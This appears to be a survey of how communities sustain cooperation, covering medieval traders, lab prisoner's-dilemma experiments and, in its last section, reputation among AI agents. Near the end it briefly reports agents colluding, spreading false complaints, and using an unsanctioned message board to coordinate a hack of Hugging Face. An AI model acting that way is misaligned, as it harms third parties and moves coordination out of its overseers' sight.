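Harbord noticed a gap in this argument. Suppose a merchant discovers that his agent has cheated him, and no other merchant knows. If he keeps the agent at the same wage, the agent has enough reason to be honest from now on. A new agent would be no better, and finding one takes trouble, so the merchant keeps the cheat. Agents expect this, and all of them cheat. Greif's equilibrium holds only if changing agents costs nothing or if every merchant sees what every agent does. Harbord doubts both because, according to the letters, breaking with an agent was costly and traders sometimes kept their affairs secret.

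His remedy comes from Greif's own evidence that the traders shunned a cheat only until he compensated his victim. In the example, an agent who has taken 10 would pay up to 8.96 to keep his job and his reputation, and having to pay that much is enough to deter him from cheating. A merchant now has a reason to threaten dismissal, because the threat gets most of his money back.

It also gives the merchant a reason to invent accusations. Harbord assumes that if a merchant is caught lying, other traders may cheat him for one period without punishment, which resembles a practice Greif found in the letters. With the numbers above, false accusations are unprofitable if the merchant expects to be caught at least 48% of the time. Greif reports that agents did important business in front of other members and named these witnesses in their letters, so a merchant could check an agent's story and an agent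 could defend himself.

Compensation also limits the harm from mistakes. If merchants permanently shunned every suspect, they would eventually run short of agents with good reputations and trade would collapse. Harbord also points out that the wage model fits the traders' arrangements poorly. The traders often acted as one another's agents without pay, in what historians call formal friendships, so the reward for honesty was usually a partner's future services.

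### The case of Abūn ben Sadaqa

In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012), Edwards and Ogilvie rejected Greif's account. They argued that none of his examples shows a coalition and that the traders used the courts to enforce agency agreements. But they accepted that some traders belonged to a network of trusted associates that helped enforce contracts informally.

*The Maghribi traders* (Greif 2012) answered Edwards and Ogilvie case by case. The first case was that of Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem suspected of embezzling another man's money. Greif had written that merchants as far away as Sicily then stopped dealing with him. Edwards and Ogilvie objected that Abūn's accusers had gone to court, that they accused him of robbing the government, and that his victim may not have been a trader. They also thought that the damage to his reputation merely supplemented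 legal sanctions, and that the traders who reprimanded him were 315 miles away, much nearer than Sicily.

Greif replied that the word translated as "court" is *majlis*, which could mean any place where people gathered, such as a courtyard or reception hall. Abūn worried that rumours that he had robbed the government might reach the authorities, but a man who had really robbed it would have been in prison or on the run. Gil identified the money as the estate of a Maghribi trader from Sicily who had died in Jerusalem. Abūn complained mostly about his reputation.

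Greif seems right about the court and the government, but one of his quotations is weaker evidence of community punishment than it appears. Abūn wrote to a former business associate, Hayyim, that Hayyim was ashamed to receive his letters. In a footnote, Greif identifies the dead trader as Hayyim's father, so Hayyim may have been reacting as a victim. Another letter, in which Abūn complains that nobody in the region will go into business with him, is better evidence. The historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, concludes that Abūn cleared his name but had little success in keeping or extending his network. If so, people he had not harmed kept avoiding him after the accusation had failed.

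### How often did traders sue?

Greif had always accepted that the traders took some disputes to Jewish and Muslim courts, but he claimed that courts did little to make agents trustworthy. He also defended this claim in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008). According to his 2012 reply, the works that Edwards and Ogilvie cite contain only four disputes over agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim ones. One of the four appears 13 times in their footnotes, described in nine different ways.

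Edwards and Ogilvie answer that the surviving papers are a biased sample, so nobody can use them to measure how much the courts mattered. Greif objects that in 2008 they had claimed that the same papers showed widespread use of the courts. His objection is fair, but the sample is still flawed, because people did not deposit their papers systematically and no trader's correspondence is complete. Court documents are the largest group of historical papers in the store, so if traders had often sued over agents in the Jewish court, more traces would probably survive. Papers from Muslim courts were less likely to end up in a synagogue.

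A small number of punishments doesn't settle the matter either, because an effective threat of exclusion and an effective court would both deter cheating and leave few letters that mention it.

The documents show that traders sometimes sued and sometimes shunned people, and that they could use one to reinforce the other. Harbord quotes a trader in a lawsuit before the rabbinical court of Fustat who wished his opponent had given way, so that he would not have to "make known his doings to the communities of Israel in east and west." Harbord also mentions Joseph Lebdi, who took other merchants' goods on a voyage to India in the 1090s, was shipwrecked and faced many lawsuits on his return. Goldberg's 2012 book on the Geniza merchants likewise describes traders who managed distant agents through both gossip and the law.

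The two sides disagree most about how much each method contributed to honesty, which the documents cannot show. Greif maintains that the Maghribis relied mainly on their reputation in the whole group, while Genoese traders of the twelfth century relied more on courts and on the threat of losing a particular merchant's business. He attributes the difference to a more collectivist culture among the Maghribis. Edwards and Ogilvie find the similarities between the Maghribis and European merchants more striking than the differences.

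### A judge who keeps a list

At the Champagne fairs, merchants from many cities dealt with people they might not meet again for years. In 1990 Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast modelled how a judge could keep these merchants honest without the power to seize goods or imprison anyone. In their model, the judge only hears complaints, awards damages and keeps a list of people who have not paid.

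Strangers meet at random and play the prisoner's dilemma. Before a deal, each can pay Q to ask the judge whether the other has an unpaid award against him. Only those who have asked may sue. After the deal, a victim can pay C to bring a case, and the judge, who always discovers the truth, orders the cheat to pay J. If the cheat refuses, the judge permanently lists him as having an unpaid award. Merchants deal honestly only if both have asked and neither is on the list.

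Let g = 1, δ = 0.9, Q = 0.05, C = 0.3 and J = 1.5. Every step is then worth its cost:

| Step | What it costs | What it brings | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the partner | 0.05 | An honest deal worth 1, instead of 0 | Q ≤ 1 |
| Deal honestly | The extra 1 from cheating | Avoids an award of 1.5 | J ≥ g |
| Sue a cheat | 0.3 | An award of 1.5 | J ≥ C |
| Pay the award | 1.5 | Future trade worth 0.9 × 0.95/0.1 = 8.55 | J ≤ δ(1−Q)/(1−δ) |

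Any award J between 1 and 8.55 would work here. With J = 1, the lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation is about 0.51 in a fair of any size, compared with 0.93 for contagion among 1,000 people.

In equilibrium every merchant is honest, so the judge never has anyone to report and gives every inquirer the same answer. If that answer were all merchants got for their fee, they would stop paying, and the judge might close his office. They pay because a merchant who hasn't inquired can't sue, so his partner can safely cheat him.

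The list also requires little information. The judge distinguishes cheating from justified punishment once, in the lawsuit, and later partners need to know only whether a merchant has left an award unpaid.

The judge must be honest too. A merchant in the example would pay up to 9.5 to avoid a false listing, while the judge earns at most 0.05 a period from that merchant's questions. He therefore gains from extortion if the threat stays secret. But if 1,000 merchants would all stop using him once they learned that he demanded bribes, he would lose up to 50 a period. Milgrom, North and Weingast therefore examined the judge's incentives as well as the merchants'.

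### Was there a Law Merchant?

Milgrom, North and Weingast presented their judge as a stylised version of the Law Merchant, the commercial rules that medieval merchants supposedly developed for themselves and shared across Europe. Historians have challenged both the judge and the rules. In a separate 2012 paper, Edwards and Ogilvie argued that public authorities enforced contracts at the Champagne fairs. The counts of Champagne ran the fairs, and their officials could use force, so a defaulter risked more than losing future trade.

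Stephen Sachs studied the records of the fair court at St Ives in England and argued in 2006 that merchants there followed local custom rather than a uniform law of their own. Emily Kadens reached a similar conclusion in 2012 about merchant custom more generally. The model doesn't need a uniform law, since one fair with one list is enough. But if defaulters feared the count's officers, the fairs are poor evidence that the list alone would have worked.

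### Guilds and rulers

Merchants also had to worry about the rulers of the cities they visited, who could tax them unfairly or take their goods. In 1994 Greif, Milgrom and Weingast argued that merchant guilds made rulers' promises believable by organising boycotts.

Suppose a ruler can seize goods worth 5 from one merchant, and each merchant's visits bring him 0.4 a period in tax. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, losing that merchant's future visits costs him 3.6, so he takes the goods. If ten merchants would stay away in response, he would lose 36, so he leaves the goods alone.

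Individual merchants are tempted to break a boycott, because goods become scarce in the city and the ruler can offer excellent terms to anyone who comes, with good reason to treat that merchant well. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast therefore concluded that news and anger were not enough to sustain a boycott, and that the guild had to be able to punish its own members. A guild with exclusive trading rights at home could threaten to withdraw them from members who broke the boycott. In 1284, for example, German towns cut off grain to Norway, and the shortage forced the Norwegians to settle.

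### When trade outgrows the community

Reputation works less well as merchants trade with people farther away. Avinash Dixit modelled this in 2003 with traders spread around a circle. Distant partners offer larger gains, but traders meet them less often, and news of cheating is less likely to reach people far from the victim.

In a simplified version, traders live along a circular road and are equally likely to meet anyone on it. News of cheating travels 10 miles in each direction from the victim. A trader gains 1 by cheating but loses 3 if his next partner has heard about it. On a 40-mile road, half of the possible partners hear the news, so the expected loss is 1.5 and traders are honest. On an 80-mile road, only a quarter hear it, so the expected loss is 0.75 and traders cheat even their next-door neighbours.

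In Dixit's full model, traders stay honest with close neighbours, but the distance over which people can trust one another may shrink as the trading world grows. Courts have a fixed cost, so they are worthwhile only in large communities. Middling communities can do worst because they are too big for reputation to work well and too small to pay for courts.

### Paying someone to punish

Courts and police also need a reason to do their jobs. Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare community enforcement with punishment by specialized enforcers. Producers choose how much effort to put into work that benefits everyone else. An enforcer produces nothing, but can spend effort to hurt a producer who shirks. If he doesn't, all producers stop working. He benefits from their work, so this form of community enforcement gives him a reason to punish.

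In a group of 11 people with a discount factor of δ = 0.2, a producer who makes effort x gives every other person a gain of √x. Without an enforcer, everybody threatens to stop working if one person shirks, and this threat can sustain an effort of up to 4 from each person. Alternatively, one of the 11 becomes an enforcer, and each unit of effort he spends on punishment does m units of harm. The community can also add a punishment that Acemoglu and Wolitzky call repentance, in which the other producers stop working for one period while the offender works as usual.

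| Arrangement | Highest effort per producer | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcer | 4.0 | 176 |
| Enforcer, m = 0.5 | 1.6 | 109 |
| Enforcer and repentance, m = 0.5 | 4.6 | 169 |
| Enforcer, m = 2 | 25 | 250 |
| Enforcer and repentance, m = 2 | 10.2 | 218 |

When the enforcer is effective, adding community punishment makes producers work less. The enforcer makes the effort to punish only because he expects producers to keep working. If they stop for a period, he has less to gain and punishes less severely, and when m is above 1, this loss outweighs the extra deterrence. When m is below 1, community punishment is worth adding. At m = 0.5, though, the group does even better without an enforcer, because he could work as a producer instead.

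The trade-off is weaker if producers can shut out an offender while still working for the enforcer. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that the best arrangement is then to use the enforcer either alone or with a short period of ostracism. The enforcer never needs to punish an offender more than once, because further punishment would make the offender less willing to return to work.

Enforcers can also do better than contagion when players see only their own matches, if players are very patient and the enforcers are effective enough. News of an enforcer's failure spreads more slowly than news of a producer's, because a witness has to see both the offence and the failure to punish it. This disadvantage disappears when players are very patient.

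They also make accidents less dangerous than under contagion, because cooperation collapses only if a producer slips and the enforcer then fails to respond. In the town of 1,000, someone slips about every ten periods. If enforcers were as reliable as everyone else, one would fail to respond to a slip only about once in 100,000 periods.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky liken these two systems to the Maghribis' reliance on reputation and the Genoese reliance on courts, and cite Greif's argument that the Genoese system proved more efficient as trade expanded. Their model gives enforcers no opportunity to rob the people they protect. They acknowledge this danger, which merchants faced whenever a ruler controlled the port.

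## Laboratory experiments with strangers

Laboratory experiments can test whether the threat that defection will spread is enough to sustain cooperation among strangers who have no courts, names or conversation. Historical cases such as the Champagne fairs, which had judges, cannot isolate that threat. Experimenters usually seat students at computers, match them at random in every round and pay them according to their results in a prisoner's dilemma. After each round, the computer draws a random number to decide whether the game continues, and the probability of continuing serves as the discount factor δ.

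### Fixed partners and changing partners

Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, put University of Pittsburgh undergraduates in groups of 14. In some groups, each student kept the same partner until the game ended. In others, students met a random partner every round and learned only what happened in their own matches. Each student earned 20 cents if both cooperated and 10 cents if both defected. If only one defected, that student earned 30 cents and the other earned nothing. These payoffs give g = ℓ = 1, as in the parcel swap. With a continuation probability of 0.9, the contagion strategy is a sequential equilibrium in groups of up to 30 students, and possibly in larger ones.

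The two versions began with similar cooperation rates, 48% in the first round with fixed partners and 43% with changing partners. Each group played a series of games totalling about 100 rounds. Over the whole session, students with fixed partners cooperated 55% of the time and those with changing partners 7.5%. In the second half, the rates were 63% and 4.5%.

Groups of six cooperated little more than groups of 14, although a player who defects in a small group should face defection in return much sooner. With changing partners, the groups of six cooperated 15% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant.

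This collapse does not prove that the students rejected the contagion strategy. If 43% of a group cooperate in the first round and everyone then follows the strategy, about 18% will cooperate in the second round and 3% in the third. Cooperation may have collapsed because too many students defected at the start. Permanent defection by everyone is also an equilibrium, and the students had no way to agree on a better one.

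Some students kept trying to cooperate, and cooperation jumped whenever a new game began, then fell again. In the first half of the sessions, 22 of the 56 students with changing partners cooperated more than 10% of the time, but only nine did in the second half. Everyone saw the random number after each round, so the students could have used it to signal an amnesty, as in Ellison's strategy, but they never established a lasting return to cooperation.

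Duffy and Ochs also changed how players were paired partway through four sessions. Two groups that had learned to cooperate with fixed partners stopped almost at once when their partners began to change. Two other groups, which had learned to defect against changing partners, quickly began to cooperate when they got fixed ones.

### How much honesty is worth

In *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, Camera and Casari (2009) obtained much more cooperation from students at Purdue University. The students played in groups of four, with a continuation probability of 0.95 and payoffs equivalent to g = ℓ = 1/3. Those who saw only their own matches cooperated 59.5% of the time, and the rate rose from 55% in the first two games to 67% in the last two. When Camera and Casari ran the same game with groups of 14, cooperation fell to 24%.

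Contagion is an equilibrium in all these experiments, but the incentive to cooperate varies widely. The table compares the value of always cooperating with that of being the first to cheat when everyone else follows the contagion strategy. Payoffs are scaled so that one round of mutual cooperation is worth 1.

| Experiment | Group size | Value of honesty | Value of cheating | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
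| Duffy and Ochs | 14 | 10 | 6.2 | 7.5% |
| Duffy and Ochs | 6 | 10 | 4.5 | 15% |
| Camera and Casari | 14 | 20 | 4.5 | 24% |
| Camera and Casari | 4 | 20 | 2.6 | 59.5% |

Cooperation was common in these experiments only when honesty was worth nearly eight times as much as cheating, although in theory honesty needs to be worth only slightly more. A large margin gives people a reason to cooperate even if they doubt that everyone else will.

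With only four cases from two laboratories, other explanations are possible. A larger group is more likely to include somebody who defects in the first round, which is enough to start the spread of defection. The 14-person groups at Purdue also played only one game, so they could not learn from earlier ones. All the subjects were American undergraduates playing for small sums, and merchants with a livelihood at stake might be more careful.

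### Do victims punish everyone?

After a partner defected, students at Purdue were much less likely to cooperate with their next partner. Camera and Casari estimate that the probability of cooperating fell by 43 to 55 percentage points and had not recovered after five rounds, so on average victims punished strangers for someone else's defection.

But many students were more forgiving than the contagion strategy allows. All four members cooperated in the first round in only 36% of the groups. Under strict contagion, cooperation would soon have died out in the other groups, and the overall rate would have been far below 59.5%. If three of four players cooperate in one round, only two should cooperate in the next, because the defector's partner stops. In the experiment, three still cooperated more than half the time.

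Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2012), in *Cooperative strategies in anonymous economies*, studied individual students' play instead of averages. They found that permanent retaliation described this play poorly and that strategies varied widely. Students who consistently defected did not drive out those who consistently cooperated, although a single habitual defector would end all cooperation under the contagion strategy. Forgiveness may therefore have sustained cooperation, even though it weakened the threat that is supposed to support it. Students did not get better at coordinating on cooperative strategies with experience.

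Duffy and Ochs had 42 other students play a single round in groups of 14. Beforehand, each student stated how many of the other 13 would have to cooperate for him or her to do so too. A third said they would never cooperate. Among the rest, the median answer was eight.

The same students then played the repeated game with changing partners, predicting before each round how many others would cooperate. Those who had been willing to cooperate under some condition cooperated only 6.5% of the time. Their stated thresholds and predictions accounted for 84% of their choices, so they seem to have defected mainly because they expected others to. Duffy and Ochs conclude that students treated the repeated game much like a single round. They caution that asking people to state a strategy first may have made them stick to it.

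### Paying to punish

In another version of the Purdue experiment, a student could pay 5 points after each match to take 10 points from the partner. Students who had cooperated with a defector paid to punish 58% of the time, and cooperation rose from 59.5% to 74%. In theory, this option should change nothing, because punishing costs money, nobody outside the match sees it, and the punisher may not meet the offender again for some time.

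Punishment seems to have helped mostly by changing how victims behaved afterwards. Victims who paid to punish cooperated in the next round 75.5% of the time, compared with 46.7% for victims who did not. Defectors who were punished cooperated next time 34.5% of the time, compared with 24.1% for those who were not. Paying to hurt the offender apparently gave victims an alternative to defecting against innocent strangers. This evidence is not conclusive, because people who chose to punish may have been more cooperative to begin with.

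Punishment also used up most of the money gained from the extra cooperation. Students achieved 65% of the possible gains from cooperation when they could punish and 59.5% when they could not.

### Larger groups can make contagion stronger

In these experiments, people always met in pairs, so a defection directly affected only one other person. Duffy and Xie kept the population at 12 and varied the size of the matching group, the number of people who play together in each round. With a matching group of six, for instance, the population splits at random into two groups every round, and each person's payoff depends on how many of the other five cooperate.

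Let g be the gain from defecting, measured against what each person gains when everyone cooperates instead of defecting. Being the only cooperator costs the same amount, so ℓ = g. At δ = 0.9, the contagion strategy is an equilibrium for the following values:

| People who play together | Smallest g at which victims punish | Largest g at which nobody cheats first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 | 2.4 |
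| 3 | 0.18 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 0.005 | 5.7 |
| 12 | 0 | 9 |

Both conditions become easier to meet as the matching group grows, because a defection reaches more people at once. When all 12 play together, the upper limit is δ/(1−δ) = 9, the same as for a fixed pair.

Duffy and Xie placed one student with 11 computer players in each population. The computer players followed the contagion strategy, and the students knew this, so they did not have to guess how the others would play. The continuation probability was 0.75 and g was 1. At that probability, contagion deters cheating only if g is at most about 0.7 in pairs or 1.8 in groups of six. Students therefore had a reason to cheat in pairs but not in groups of six.

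The 12 students who played in pairs cooperated 36% of the time, both overall and in the second half of the session. The 10 who played in sixes cooperated 80% of the time overall and 87% in the second half. The students in sixes had learned how quickly their own defection led others to defect against them. In pairs, defecting was the profitable choice, and students who had seen only cooperation still defected 44% of the time.

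There was only one session of each kind, but the result suggests that students can respond sensibly to the threat of contagion when they are sure that others will carry it out. The failures at Pittsburgh may therefore have come more from doubt about other people than from difficulty in understanding the incentives. The experiment does not show that larger groups of people would cooperate more, because the computer players always began by cooperating and additional people might not. Duffy and Xie expected doubt about others to be worse in larger groups.

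### What students knew about their partners

In the Pittsburgh experiment, information about partners helped cooperation much less than keeping partners fixed did. In one version, students saw the average payoff from their partner's last match, and in another they saw the partner's last move. Cooperation was about 17% in both, compared with 7.5% without information and 55% with fixed partners. Only the increase from showing the average payoff was statistically significant.

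The weak effect of the partner's last move fits the theory of first-order records, in which players have no strict reason to punish a bad record when g = ℓ.

Camera and Casari tested two kinds of public information in groups of four. When students saw every move in the group but not who had made it, they cooperated 58.6% of the time, no more than when they saw only their own matches. When they also saw who had made each move, cooperation rose to 81.5%. Each version involved only 40 students, who formed 50 groups over five games. The statistical tests treat these groups as independent even though the same students appear in several of them, which overstates the evidence.

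Names helped mainly because students could retaliate against the person who had cheated them. They kept cooperating with others and largely ignored what a partner had done to third parties. With these payoffs, retaliation within pairs is enough to sustain cooperation in a group of four if δ is at least 0.5. The highest cooperation rate in the experiment is therefore weak evidence about community enforcement.

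Other experiments have found larger effects of information, though these did not always last. Schwartz, Young and Zvinakis showed players different parts of a partner's history in groups of 10 to 14, with a continuation probability of about 0.89. Camera and Casari report that cooperation in that experiment averaged 19% and fell from 25% in the first two games to 11% in the last three. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels showed people a score reflecting a partner's past behaviour. According to Duffy and Ochs, when generosity was expensive, people in that experiment gave much more with the score than without it. But the game had a known last round, so purely selfish players would never have given anything.

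Duffy, Xie and Lee studied a trust game, in which one player decides whether to trust another with money and the other decides whether to return any. They report that information about past play significantly increased both trust and reciprocity among randomly matched players. Information has a simpler role in this game than in the prisoner's dilemma, because only one player can cheat.

### Tokens and voluntary help

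Camera and Casari also studied tokens, in *The coordination value of monetary exchange* (2012). In each pair, one randomly chosen member could help the other. According to Camera and Gioffrè, groups had four members, the continuation probability was 0.93, and both partners earned 8 points if there was no help. Help raised the recipient's payoff by 12 points, to 20, and lowered the helper's by 6, to 2. In theory, a contagion norm could sustain help in every match.

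Students did not develop such a norm. When the experimenters gave them worthless tokens, they began to trade help for tokens, and cooperation became more frequent and more predictable. The tokens gave students an obvious rule to follow, although in theory strangers could have cooperated without them. A student deciding whether to help for a token needs to believe only that somebody will later accept it, and does not have to guess how others would react to a refusal.

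If tokens worked only as records of past help, public records should do at least as well. When experimenters also tested individual records like those of a credit bureau, they found only weak evidence that tokens work only as records. People may find tokens easier to use than histories because tokens need no interpretation.

Camera, Casari and Bigoni's 2013 experiment extended the helping game to groups of 4, 8 and 32. Everyone could see whether people in other pairs had helped, but not who they were. In theory, group size should not matter with this information, because everyone can stop helping as soon as one person refuses. A δ of 0.67 is then enough to sustain help in a group of any size, and the experiment used 0.93.

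In practice, people helped less in larger groups when there were no tokens, while tokens kept help going. In small groups, however, tokens may displace help that people would otherwise give freely. This could be because people start to expect payment, which someone without tokens cannot offer.

The token experiments fixed the size of the group. In *Money and the Scale of Cooperation* (2015), Bigoni, Camera and Casari let people choose between a partnership with little to gain and a larger group of strangers with more to gain. Money was again unnecessary in theory, but making it available led people to interact on a larger scale. Tokens may therefore matter partly because they make people willing to deal with strangers, an effect that experiments with a fixed group size would miss.

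## Populations of copyable AI agents

In Duffy and Xie's experiment, students knew that every computer player followed one fixed rule. People cannot be as sure how the AI agents that now deal with one another online will behave. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person or firm, such as buying data or hiring another agent for part of a job. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, counted more than 170,000 registrations in one open agent registry in the three and a half months after its January 2026 launch. These agents often know nothing about one another, like traders in an anonymous market. But an operator can start a thousand copies of an agent, stop them an hour later and start a thousand more under new names.

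### What the community punishes

*How to Count AIs* (2026) tells a story in which agents built on different companies' models work together, and considers how many AI actors took part. One could count 18 agents, each with its own tasks and memory, group them by model, or treat them all as one because they acted together. The choice determines whom others should shun after being cheated.

| What others shun | How the operator can escape | Who else suffers |
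|---|---|---|
| One running copy | Stop it and start another | Nobody |
| An account or key | Open another | Other agents that share it |
| A model | Switch to a different model | Everyone else who uses that model |
| The person or firm behind the agent | Act through somebody else | The operator's honest agents |

Shunning a single copy of an AI agent achieves nothing if that copy was about to stop running anyway, while shunning every agent that runs on the same model punishes thousands of users who did nothing wrong. *How to Count AIs* therefore proposes a "thin" identity that connects an agent's actions to the person or firm it acts for (its human principal).

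Responsibility is harder to trace when agents hire one another. Srinivasan (2026) describes systems in which a main agent splits a request among specialist agents, often from different companies. A customer who is cheated may not know which agent was responsible. Srinivasan argues that the legal frameworks now being developed assume a single agent and are already out of date.

Even a permanent name can be misleading, because an operator can replace the program behind it. A seller might earn excellent ratings with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that classic reputation systems for computer networks assume fairly stable identities and do not directly address cases where the code behind an identity is replaced.

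### The price of a new name

A good name deters cheating only if an agent loses more by replacing it than it gains by cheating. Suppose an honest deal is worth 1 and the discount factor δ is 0.99. If a cheater has one permanent name and everyone shuns it, the cheater loses 0.99/0.01 = 99 in later dealings. If the cheater can buy a new name at price F, and others treat newcomers like anyone else, it loses only F. Requiring newcomers to complete ten deals from which they gain nothing adds 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.5, to that loss.

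| Price of a fresh name | Penalty if newcomers are trusted at once | Penalty if newcomers earn nothing from ten deals |
|---|---|---|
| No fresh name available | 99 | 99 |
| 50 | 50 | 59.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 14.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 9.5 |

The largest gain from cheating that the community can deter equals the penalty. In the parcel swap, where cheating gains 1, a price of 0.5 for a new name is too low to deter it unless newcomers pay dues. Opening a thousand names doesn't change the comparison, because the gain and the cost both grow in proportion to the number of names.

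When agents can take new names freely, imposing dues on newcomers is the only remaining way to deter cheating, as in Friedman and Resnick's model of cheap pseudonyms. Dues burden honest newcomers as much as cheats. An agent that makes 20 deals under its own name and then disappears would lose half of them to dues. Dues are bearable only if the name outlasts the running copy, for example because it belongs to the operator.

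### Short lives, fast meetings and identical copies

The calculations that follow are inferences from models of human populations, not results from experiments with agents.

Agents can meet much faster than people, so future deals matter more relative to any single one. With one meeting a day, retaliation within pairs worked for up to about 7,300 townspeople. At the same yearly discount rate, one meeting a second raises the limit to about 630 million. But agents must then keep their names for years and remember everyone who has cheated them. If a name lasts an hour on average, the limit falls to about 3,600.

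Contagion is more dangerous when agents interact quickly. If each agent played one match per second, defection would spread through a billion agents in about 32 matches, or roughly half a minute. If each agent also defected by mistake once in 10,000 matches, there would be about 100,000 mistakes every second, and cooperation would never last long enough for the threat of losing it to deter defection.

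Copies also change the problem of habitual defectors. Sugaya and Wolitzky's impossibility result requires the number of habitual defectors to have a smooth distribution, which can fail when copies of one model all defect together. Suppose 1,000 agents run on ten models, with 100 agents on each, and each model has a 1% chance of always defecting. The number of habitual defectors is then always a multiple of 100. If one other agent always defects, the total becomes 1, 101, 201 and so on, which never overlaps with the totals from faulty models alone. The theorem then no longer rules out cooperation, but cooperation may still be impossible.

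This way around the obstacle to cooperation is fragile because operators give their agents different instructions and tools, so some agents will defect for reasons unrelated to the model. If each agent also has an independent 1% chance of being a habitual defector, one more such defector changes the probability of any event by at most about 0.13, the same as in the town of 1,000, and the obstacle returns. Faults in the models also still do harm, with an almost 10% chance that at least 100 agents defect at once.

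*Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) treats the models as the players, on the view that a few of them guide a whole population, and proves a folk theorem for this case. If one model's behaviour departs from the agreed frequencies by more than a set tolerance, the others punish it for a fixed number of periods and then return to the agreed play. Twenty players could detect an extra defector by counting in a similar way. A deviation by a model with many users is easier to detect than a deviation by one person, but the punishment also falls on users who had no part in the decision to deviate.

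New versions of an AI agent replace old ones, much as cohorts do in overlapping-generations models. A version about to be retired has no future of its own to protect, so someone who remains must have a reason to care how it behaves. A firm has that reason if it keeps the same public record through every upgrade. If each version starts with a clean record, the firm can leave a bad record behind with every release.

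### Cooperation among copies of one model

Language models may not behave like the patient, calculating players in these theories. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran an early test with a donor game. Twelve copies of one model each started with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, one member of every pair could give its partner any part of its holdings, and the partner received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once. Donors saw what the recipient had last given and to whom, what that earlier partner had given before that, and so on for up to three steps.

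After the last round, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. This continued for ten generations, with five runs for each model. If every donor gave everything, agents would end with an average of 30,720 units.

On average, copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet grew more cooperative over the generations. Gemini 1.5 Flash did not reliably become more cooperative, and GPT-4o became less so. Cooperation grew in only three of Claude's five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50%, 53% and 54% of its holdings on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society needs some minimum of initial generosity for cooperation to grow, though five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

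Information about partners' partners seemed to matter, as it does in the theory of labels. When donors saw only the recipient's last move, Claude's improvement was weaker and Gemini's disappeared. In another version, donors could also spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's units. This option helped Claude, which almost never used it, and hurt Gemini, which used it in 14% of its encounters.

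Strategies may also have changed for reasons other than success. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, so the model may tend to write generous strategies. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) repeats this concern and includes a condition without selection in its experiment. Vallinder and Hughes also point out that real populations will mix different models.

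### Gossip and records among newer models

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in a similar game in which no two agents could meet twice. In one version, recipients sent the whole group a message about the donor's behavior, in one of five tones ranging from praise to harsh criticism. The table shows how often some of the models helped.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
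|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |

The last four, which Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models, never helped without gossip. Even with gossip, they mostly refused to help when the game had a known last round, as the theory predicts. But each agent was a donor only four times per run, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether cooperation lasts.

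Zhu and colleagues prove that nobody cooperates without gossip, but their proof assumes that no pair meets twice. An infinitely repeated game can satisfy that assumption only if the population is infinite. In a finite population, contagion can sustain cooperation without gossip. Gossip in their model also reaches everyone at once, like a public notice board, rather than passing between partners.

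The messages conveyed more than moves. When Zhu and colleagues replaced them with a single digit, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents had agreed what 0 and 1 meant. Labels also require agents to agree on their meaning. When two colluders always defected, praised each other and spread false complaints, most models still earned more than the colluders because they compared the gossip with their own experience. But one operator could run thousands of colluders, and most of the complaints would then be false.

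Raw records worked much less well. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, play four different dilemmas, with each model told to maximise its own points. The continuation probability was 0.8, while a rule with two labels needs only 0.5 in their prisoner's dilemma, which has the same payoffs as the parcel swap. The table gives average payoffs across the four games, scaled so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

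| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| One meeting, no help | 0.07 |
| New partners, with the partner's recent moves | 0.32 |
| New partners, with the moves of the partner's partners as well | 0.23 |
| The same partner throughout | 0.59 |
| A mediator who moves for those who delegate to it | 0.70 |
| Binding contracts with payments | 0.80 |

The two best arrangements depend on commitments that the experimenters' software enforced, which makes them closer to courts than to community enforcement.

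Higher-order information made results slightly worse here, although in theory it should help. The models punished defection, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. Online, this behaviour would reward agents for changing their names to erase their history.

Agents also cooperated more when records were shorter, again contrary to the theory. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may not handle long histories well. Hishiki (2026), in *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, similarly found that cooperation collapsed among agents with assigned personalities when they had long memories. The model's interpretations of its memories became more negative as the memories grew longer. A Gemini model without assigned personalities mostly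 kept cooperating.

Reputation and punishment do not explain all the cooperation that language models show. The title of *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) suggests that they may favour agents like themselves, and according to its subtitle, signals of similarity can induce cooperation. Copies of one model might then treat one another well without the threat of punishment, but agents built on other models would still need a reason to be honest.

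Vallinder and Hughes warn that cooperation between agents can be undesirable, since agents of rival firms could collude on prices. Agents can also use channels that spread reputations for unwanted coordination. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of the company Hugging Face.

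### Registries and ratings

By late 2026, engineers and lawyers had proposed several ways to give agents lasting names, and some were in use.

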